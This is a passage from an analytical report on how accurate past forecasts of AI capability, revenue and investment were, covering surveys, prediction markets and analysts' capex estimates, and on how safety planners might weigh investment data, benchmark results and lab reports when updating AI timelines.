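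This is a far better record than the tournament's, though over a shorter period. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath median makes the forecasters look slightly more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. Most people who answered before the announcement guessed too low and most who answered afterwards guessed too high, so the combined median fell in between.

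Cybench was the benchmark that forecasters clearly got wrong. Some argued that its tasks were hard but didn't check how quickly scores had been rising. Others thought developers wouldn't want to publish a high score on a hacking test, because it would attract scrutiny.

Forecasts of revenue were further off. The survey's starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have raised the correct total to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. Of the people who gave an 80 percent range for revenue, 58 percent gave one that included the true value, compared with 87 percent for RE-Bench.

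The AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and social media. Half of the forecasters expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so the group wasn't skeptical about AI. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. A good record over one year therefore helps little in deciding whose date for human-level AI to trust.

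Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting on their own and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 percent each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasters' accuracy. Most forecasters who explained the 30 percent estimate doubted that a model could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons.

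### Time horizons in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published new forecasts on January 14, 2026. The longest time horizon measured by then was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with a wide 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, each at least once. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026).

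In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast than to the March one. METR had switched to harder tasks, so Cotra may have been right about the kind of task in the old set. The March forecast may also have been an overreaction to one noisy measurement, as some FrontierMath forecasters overreacted to o3.

The largest regular source of expert forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, participants forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts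 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach eight hours at 80 percent reliability. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the May result. If the 80 percent horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found for the 50 percent horizon, AI passed eight hours in early October 2026. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027.

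The panel made a similar mistake about programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That score comes from solving five of just 15 problems, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 percent.

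AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

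The panel's experts also differed widely, which the medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some panelists must have been much closer to the truth than the median, but nobody knew in advance which ones.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys that ask thousands of researchers about human-level AI are hard to score because the event hasn't happened, but their stability and consistency are easier to check. The best known of these surveys was run in 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. It produced one median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another for the automation of all human jobs. Sarma and colleagues compare the answers with those from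 a year earlier.

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| All jobs automated | 2164 | 2116 |

The first date moved 13 years closer in one year, and the second moved 48 years closer. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But if one product can shift the median by 13 years, researchers had little firm basis for the earlier date.

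The 69-year gap between the rows is just as strange, because employers shouldn't need that long to start using machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Some delay is reasonable, since companies and laws adapt slowly, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of rapid progress did.

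Superforecasters' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26 percent of them gave at least an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Among the experts, the gap was wider, at 36 and 61 percent.

Fixed options can distort answers too. *A major flaw* criticizes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for a question that made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario would have had to choose it anyway.

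### Metaculus and betting markets

In 2023 Metaculus scored its volunteers' forecasts on all 152 of its resolved AI questions. For numerical questions it used a variant of the Brier score that scores the predicted chance of a result below each possible threshold, such as 10 percent or 11 percent on a benchmark, and averages those scores.

| | 64 yes/no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
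| Median of the crowd | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted by forecasters' past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge at all | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The crowd clearly had some forecasting skill, more so on the numerical questions. A score of 0.207 isn't impressive, but Metaculus calculates that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse on these questions nearly a quarter of the time.

A less favorable outside analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), examined 69 questions from a contest with prize money. Metaculus's forecasts narrowly beat chance and were less accurate than its average for numerical questions. They were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. These errors canceled out across the full set of questions, so the combined results showed no bias.

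Two other resolved Metaculus questions were about the resources used to train AI. In *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median forecast for the most expensive training run in a given year was $127.7 million, and the answer was $178 million. In *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, the median forecast for the largest amount of training compute was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, and the answer was 13,500, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both answers fell inside the middle half of the crowd's range. The forecasts scored 18 and 27 on a scale where zero means no better than spreading the probability evenly.

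In prediction markets, traders use real money to buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a 20 percent chance. This works badly when the event is years away, because the traders' money is tied up until then. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains how this happens.

Prediction markets can overprice unlikely events that are years away, because betting against them ties up money that could earn interest. Suppose an event five years away has a 5 percent chance, a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents, and a bank pays 5 percent interest a year. Betting against the event costs 80 cents and has a 95 percent chance of paying $1 in five years, which is worth only about 74 cents today (0.95/1.05^5). A trader would earn more on average by leaving the money in the bank, so the price stays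 at 20 cents. Betting against the event pays better than the bank only if the contract costs more than about 26 cents. For the same reason, the prices of near-certain events stay too low.

The data fit this explanation. The same paper cites a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early betting site, in which prices were less accurate the further away the closing date was. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds the same pattern on Kalshi and Polymarket, today's largest sites. In every subject, long-dated prices were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Metaculus avoids the problem because its forecasters don't stake money, and Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy there between questions less than a year away and those about two years away.

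Thin trading is a separate weakness. If only a few people bet on a question, one confident trader can set the price, and experts won't spend a day on research to win $50. In 2021 Kalshi ran markets on Covid cases that attracted an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders in one of them put the chance that German cases would pass a level they then passed at 3 percent. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) examined thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those lasting 90 days or more, which are the ones a capability forecaster would want to use.

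Prediction markets on AI are mostly small. An Asterisk article counts a few dozen, with $25 million of bets in total, mainly on which company will have the top model on a certain date. Such bets often settle based on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, which is a poor measure of capability. The article's author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI-made forecasts, but readers can easily verify the article's complaint about the questions.

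The favorite in these markets can also change within a few months. In December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 74 percent chance of having the best model at the end of March, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that by March 24, the markets gave Anthropic's Claude a 97 percent chance of being the best model. One upset is weak evidence against the markets' accuracy, since a 74 percent favorite should lose about one time in four. Even a forecaster who knew which company would lead wouldn't know from that how capable its model would be.

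### Analysts' forecasts of capex

Forecasts of investment have been wrong too. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts on average expected hyperscalers' capex to grow by about 20 percent that year. Goldman Sachs reports that it grew by more than 50 percent both times, so actual spending was at least a quarter higher than expected (1.50/1.20 = 1.25).

Analysts also underestimated capex for 2026. In December 2025, they expected $527 billion, after raising their estimate by $62 billion in a single earnings season. By October 2026, guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled $720–740 billion, about 40 percent more, without counting Oracle.

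Analysts have reasons to be cautious. They rely heavily on companies' guidance, and executives prefer to announce a modest number and raise it later. But three years of underestimates don't guarantee a fourth, and higher prices for parts explain some of the latest error, so adding 25 percent to every future estimate may overcorrect. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts began trimming their forecasts for the trillion-dollar buildout in November 2026, although companies that rent out chips said customers were lined up for years.

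A forecaster who predicts AI capability from analysts' capex forecasts adds the analysts' errors to their own. Using money already spent avoids this problem, and using signed orders greatly reduces it.

### Would investment data have corrected the errors?

In 2022, using total investment would probably have made the forecasts worse. The hyperscalers' capex was about to fall from $155 billion to $150 billion, while MATH and MMLU scores were about to jump. Some of the tournament's forecasters did consider money. One team noted "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google, and another suggested that companies might realize they were spending too much on training and cut back.

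Better forecasts of spending on training would have helped more. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports how much the tournament's forecasters expected the largest AI experiment to cost. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts up to 2050 implied growth of 6 to 11 percent a year. The experts' median was $60 million, with implied growth of 6 to 20 percent a year.

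Grok 4's training run, in 2025, would occupy 200,000 H100 chips for about three months. Even at a low price of $1 per chip per hour, that would cost more than $430 million. Spending that started at $35 million and grew by 11 percent a year would have reached that amount around 2048.

This error affected the superforecasters' longer-range views, or at least what their numbers implied. Epoch AI's model uses spending, algorithmic progress and similar inputs to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Its median was 2036 with Epoch's own settings and 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers for spending and algorithms. Slower growth in spending was the largest single reason for the difference. Some of the superforecasters' caution came from reading too much into recent costs. Several teams pointed out that the most expensive training runs had cost around $10 million for years, and concluded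 that costs had leveled off.

Prieto's results suggest the opposite. In that contest, forecasters overestimated computing power and underestimated benchmark scores. If someone had corrected only their compute forecasts, the forecasters would presumably have lowered their benchmark forecasts and been further off. The evidence is weak, because some of the compute questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. But it shows that better information about one input can make a forecast worse if the forecaster is wrong about how that input affects capability.

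In 2025, capex grew more than twice as fast as analysts had expected, but the median benchmark forecasts were about right. Someone who had known the true capex figure in January might well have raised the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and made them less accurate. We would expect this because spending takes time to produce capability, and much of the equipment companies bought in 2025 wasn't running until later.

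The capex estimate available in January 2025 would not have helped forecasters predict revenue, the biggest miss of that year. Developers need chips to serve customers, so a large expansion makes fast revenue growth possible. But analysts expected capex to grow 20 percent, which gave no hint that revenue would grow almost fivefold. Investors who saw the labs' monthly sales had much better information, but most forecasters had no access to it.

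Investment data looks more useful for 2026. By early February, the four largest spenders had announced capex of at least $640 billion, nearly 80 percent more than in 2025. The expert panel could have taken this as a reason to expect longer time horizons. That would have moved its forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough, because growth in compute accounts for perhaps a fifth to a third of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR's result for Mythos, published before the survey closed, was a better reason to revise those forecasts than any spending figure.

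### What a fair test would need

These comparisons all rely on hindsight, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether investment figures improve forecasts of AI capability. A simple experiment would randomly split forecasters into two groups. Both would get the same questions and the same history of AI test scores, and one would also get investment figures. If capital flows contain extra information about capability, that group should forecast more accurately.

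Past questions would give faster results, but people can't forget how they turned out, and a language model may have read the answers in training. Researchers would have to test formulas instead of people or language models. One formula would extend the trend in scores, and the other would also include investment. Both could use only the figures available on the day of the forecast. A test of a January 2025 forecast, for instance, couldn't use actual capex for 2025, because the best estimate of capex growth at the time was less than half the true figure.

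The researchers should also choose in advance which measure of investment to test. Capex, guidance, compute contracts and venture funding can each be measured in several ways, and someone who tries enough of them will find one that fits by chance, as with the traits of the six historical cases.

The hardest part is getting enough questions. Suppose the difference between the two groups' Brier scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.1. Researchers would need about 780 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01, say from 0.20 to 0.19. They would need about 90 to have the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03. Metaculus had 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI in 2023, and many of those probably depended on the same few models.

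For that reason, more questions about language models wouldn't help much. A good set of questions would cover fields with different funding histories, such as robotics, programming and drug design, and would include years in which investment fell. The forecasts should also range from a few months to three years ahead, because a one-year survey like the AI Digest's would miss an effect that takes two years to appear.

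The expert panel could provide a partial answer sooner. In late 2025 its median forecast was that the capacity of the world's largest data centers would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17 percent a year. The panel also forecast capacity and benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. Once those years are over, the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether the experts who were more accurate about data centers were also more accurate about benchmark scores. Some people are better at forecasting everything, so the comparison would have to account for each expert's accuracy on unrelated questions.

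## Using investment data in forecasts that matter for AI safety

Nobody has shown by experiment that investment figures improve forecasts of AI capability, but people responsible for AI safety have to plan in the meantime. They need to know how many copies of a model companies can run and who will hold the compute, and investment data help most with these questions. The data help much less with the other things they need to know, which are when AI will be able to automate AI research, when dangerous abilities such as expert hacking will appear, and how long they have to develop safeguards.

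### What investment data can answer

Every running copy of a model uses chips, so forecasters can estimate the number of copies from chip purchases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. The industry's capacity to run agents has been growing 4.6-fold a year. If OpenAI's use of agents grew at the same rate, they would run for about 14 eight-hour days per human workday by August 2027, and safeguards that rely on people reading the agents' work would become hard to maintain.

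The estimate is rough because a developer can also move chips from customers to its own researchers. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Chip deliveries can't explain a fourfold rise in two months, though a switch to more expensive models may explain part of it.

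Company accounts, leases and chip orders also show fairly well who will own the compute in a year or two. They are a poorer guide to who will use it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the compute they use. A regulator who wants to know which companies could start a very large training run also needs to see the contracts for renting compute.

Investment is only weak evidence of when AI will automate AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update gives four reasons, none of them about investment: a revised version of METR's time-horizon measurements, results for new models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and how impressive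 Claude Opus 4.6 was.

The group does use compute growth to forecast the years after that. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to reduce the pace further, before counting AI's contribution to research.

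In August the group also started using developers' revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Revenue reflects how useful customers find AI, and it pays for more compute. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn, so a forecast based on them alone would have gone wrong within months.

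Capital data are nearly useless for predicting when dangerous abilities will appear. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Nobody could have predicted that date from capex. Outside testers can at least use investment data to work out roughly when larger training runs will become possible, so that they have staff ready.

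The time left to prepare safeguards depends on when dangerous AI abilities arrive. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, planners need to know the probability that it will be needed within 18 months, which can be high even if the median forecast is three years away. A delay in building data centers for 2029 gives planners more time to prepare for the models expected that year, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of time, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous ability on existing chips.

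### Updating on an announcement and on a test

Suppose a planner gives a 30 percent chance that AI will be able to automate most AI research by the end of 2029. A hyperscaler then raises its capex guidance. The planner thinks this was 80 percent likely if the milestone is near and 60 percent likely if it isn't, because companies often raise guidance to keep up with rivals or serve existing customers. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33:

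30/70 × 1.33 = 0.57, which is a probability of 36 percent

Now suppose the planner instead learns that agents have completed week-long research projects without help. If that result was 40 percent likely with the milestone near and 10 percent likely otherwise, its likelihood ratio is 4:

30/70 × 4 = 1.71, which is a probability of 63 percent

The test moves the forecast by 33 points, and the announcement moves it by 6. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two updates doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. If the planner thought a rise in guidance was 90 percent likely with the milestone near and 50 percent likely otherwise, the announcement would still raise the forecast to only 44 percent.

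Under the same assumptions, a failure to raise guidance is more informative than a rise. Its probability is 20 percent if the milestone is near and 40 percent if it isn't, so the forecast falls from 30 to 18 percent. This drop applies only if the planner doesn't know why the company held back. Late suppliers caused Microsoft's October cut, so it should not have changed the forecast.

### Counting the same opinion twice

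If all five hyperscalers raise their guidance, applying the ratio of 1.33 five times is valid only if the companies decide independently. In that case, the combined ratio is 4.2 and the forecast is 64 percent, slightly higher than after the successful test. The table shows what happens when the companies may all be following one leader.

| How the five companies decide | Combined likelihood ratio | Forecast |
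|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 4.2 | 64% |
| Even chance that all follow one leader | 1.7 | 42% |
| All follow one leader | 1.3 | 36% |

In the middle row, all five raise their guidance with a probability of 56 percent if the milestone is near (the average of 80 percent and 0.8^5) and 34 percent if it isn't. An even chance of copying removes most of the apparent evidence. Spending decisions can also be linked without copying, because several hyperscalers rely on contracts with OpenAI, most buy chips from Nvidia, and all can read METR's results. If a test result persuaded them to spend more, a planner who has already counted the test should give the spending no further weight.

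Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND study of forecasting methods, rate both capital investment and compute trends as highly robust signals. They use "robust" to mean consistent and independent, not accurate in predicting dates. Even the independence is doubtful here, since the investment pays for the compute, so the two ratings shouldn't be taken as two strong reasons to expect rapid progress.

Evidence about capability can overlap in the same way. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for automation to 2027 because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. Before then, the team member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50 percent chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. Someone who raises a forecast because of METR's estimate, and again because the team now expects automation in 2027, has counted the same investigation of one company twice.

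### Would a crash mean more time?

People disagree about whether a collapse in AI investment should lengthen AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level. Their arguments often combine the loss of compute with a supposed discovery that the technology was worse than investors thought.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post about large language models, treats a bubble mainly as evidence about the technology. It argues that companies on a quick path to artificial general intelligence would not be in a bubble, so if they are in one, language models aren't that path and there is more time to prepare. But the post accepts that AI could transform the economy while its developers fail to profit, because open models only months behind the best ones limit what they can charge. The same competition could ruin investors in a system that did lead to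 general intelligence. The post's other evidence included slow progress outside coding, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that point outdated.

One reply to the post covers only compute. It projects that the largest models of 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as the best models deployed when the reply was written, and that a burst bubble might cut this by up to a factor of three. That would still leave roughly 70 to 130 times as much. At the projection's average growth rate, a threefold loss is about one year of progress. The delay would be longer if spending had leveled off by then, as the reply predicts, because developers would have to wait for cheaper chips to make up the difference.

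After Todd wrote about a possible crash in AI shares, a reader argued that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because a crash would stop the exponential growth of both spending and the number of researchers, each of which affects progress. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he argued that shares can crash without investment falling much, and that past purchases have already determined much of the growth in compute over the next couple of years. By the time a cut had any effect, he added, new advances might have attracted more money. The reader accepted this and became less worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other. Todd also noted that AI spending now relies more on debt than when he first wrote, which makes a cut more likely to follow a crash.

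Transformer points out that almost no forecast of general intelligence allows for a slowdown in investment, so a crash would probably push back most of the predicted dates. It also suggests that rich companies that survived the crash could buy compute very cheaply. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School explains there that AI data centers are poor at storage, backup and most other ordinary work, and are often far from users. Their owners would therefore have few buyers outside AI, which makes it more likely that the chips would keep running AI.

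Planners can estimate the two effects separately. Suppose the 30 percent chance by the end of 2029 consists of 8 points for 2027, 10 for 2028 and 12 for 2029, and a crash early in 2027 halves new chip orders. Most of the chips for 2027 are already installed or on their way, so the 2027 figure stays at 8. If the crash removes a quarter of the chance for 2028 and half of the chance for 2029, those figures fall to 7.5 and 6, and the total falls to 21.5 percent.

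Whether the forecast should fall further depends on what caused the crash. If larger training runs had stopped producing better models, the planner should treat those results as important evidence, without also counting the fall in prices. If rising interest rates caused the crash, it is not evidence about AI. A planner who can't find the cause might guess that a crash is 25 percent likely if the milestone is near and 35 percent likely if it isn't. That alone would lower the original forecast from 30 to 23 percent, and both effects together would lower it to about 17. A planner who can test the models directly has little reason to make this further reduction.

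### Reacting to share prices

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress. A safety planner who took the fall in share prices as a sign that there was more time to prepare would have relaxed just as evidence of faster progress came out.

A long crash could also weaken safety work itself. The forum post on language models predicts that funders will move on and AI safety will lose status, because people will dismiss warnings about powerful AI as advertising for companies that have just failed. Some of this could happen within months, while developers were still training models on chips they bought before the crash, so safety work might shrink before capability growth slowed.

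Planners shouldn't react to small changes in a forecast. Suppose a monitoring program costs $100 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of harm if AI automated research that year. The program is worth its cost if the chance of that happening is above 5 percent. In the crash example, the chance for 2027 was 8 percent, and even a planner who treated the crash as bad news about AI would lower it only to about 6 percent. That is still above 5 percent, so the program should continue.

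This reasoning works only if the estimates of the harm avoided and the safeguard's cost are realistic. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that badly designed rules can favor large companies over startups and hold back useful defenses. A program that cost $500 million would be worthwhile only if the forecast probability were at least 25 percent, so an 8 percent forecast wouldn't justify it.

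Rising shares can cause the opposite mistake. A government that took a jump in Anthropic's share price as proof of an imminent breakthrough might rush out poorly written rules or move scarce testers to the wrong company. If no breakthrough followed, people would be less likely to believe its next warning. Sarma and colleagues add that optimistic forecasts can attract funding and talent, which speeds up development. Forecasters who then cite that funding as confirmation are partly citing an effect of their own predictions.

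### Measures closer to research automation

The most direct evidence of when AI will automate AI research is how much of that research it does now. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives the main results.

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
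| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% (August–October) |

These figures measure nearly what a safety planner wants to know, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could greatly affect the results. If agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, and a fifth of the assigned tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 24 percent. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and assign easy tasks half the time, the rate rises to 45 percent, even though the agents haven't improved.

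The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI's September report found that researchers gave agents longer and more complex work as the year went on, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. The word "unaided" matters too, because the report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

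Counts of code or experiments are easier to collect but measure research progress less directly. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that other work can become a bottleneck when coding gets faster, though not all his colleagues agree. If researchers spend half their time coding and still have to do the other half of their work, even instant coding would at most double their speed. They could also write far more code just by testing more weak ideas.

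Lifland and colleagues prefer to estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI developer's software engineers. They find how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend. If uplift were 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months, the excess would reach 4 after 18 months, and engineers would work five times as fast as without AI. With this method, forecasters don't have to decide what time horizon is equivalent to replacing a programmer, which nobody knows. But they do need a reliable estimate of today's uplift, and estimates usually come from the engineers themselves.

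The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. In the formula Tadepalli used for software progress, losing 30 percent of compute slows progress by about 15 percent, and losing 40 percent of labor slows it by about 25 percent. Agents worth that much would speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. As a rough comparison, Lifland and colleagues derive a factor of about 1.7 from METR's estimates for Anthropic. The gap may reflect a real difference between the companies, but asking busy researchers a hypothetical question is also a poor way to measure the speedup. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff was little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers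 to such questions.

The larger weakness is that the labs measure and publish these figures themselves. They have reason to choose measures that show fast progress, which impresses investors, and to keep alarming ones private for fear of regulation. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, then announced, based on its own measurements, that it had reached it. A planner might therefore give a lab's result a likelihood ratio of 2 where the same result from an independent tester would get 4. A ratio of 2 would raise the 30 percent forecast to 46 percent, which is still higher than it would be after a rise in capex guidance.

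Independent testers can correct only part of this. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, whose results are easier for outsiders to check but which may lag behind the labs' internal models. Mowshowitz observes that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting acceleration. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR had access to data on those models, but it says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved whether progress had accelerated.

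### When a capital event should prompt a review

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would make planners reconsider their assumptions. Their examples, both about capability, are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, the 50 percent time horizon on checkable tasks will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027.

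They advise against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and many other thresholds without causing a dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant. A recent case is the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it, but METR's evidence is consistent with a wide range of speeds. A trigger should therefore start a review in which people decide what to do.

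A capital event deserves a review if it substantially changes how much compute a developer will have, when the compute will arrive or who will control it.

| Event | Review? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A developer will have half or twice the R&D compute that the safety plan assumed | Yes | Dates of large training runs, number of agents |
| Hyperscalers cancel many chip orders | Yes | Forecasts from the delivery dates onwards |
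| A failing developer sells its data centers or models | Yes | Whether the buyer has adequate safeguards |
| A developer moves many chips from customers to research | Yes | Speed of its internal research |
| Capex guidance rises because parts cost more | No | |
| AI shares rise or fall sharply in a week | No | |
| A lab raises money at a higher valuation | Only if it will buy much more compute | Size and date of the compute purchase |

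Under these rules, Nvidia's investment in SSI should have prompted a review, because SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, but SSI's $32 billion valuation should not have. Microsoft cut its spending guidance by $5 billion, about 3 percent of its planned spending, which is too little to change a safety plan.

Outsiders usually can't see a developer move chips from serving customers to research, although this may be the most important of these events for near-term capability. OpenAI has proposed legally requiring AI companies to track and publicly report their progress towards AI that improves itself. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue for standard measurements inside the labs, and note that a company may not want to be the first to disclose its measurements while its competitors keep theirs secret.

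A review that leads to restrictions should also track where the compute goes. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the number of chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, so an observer who tracked only total compute would hardly have noticed the restriction.
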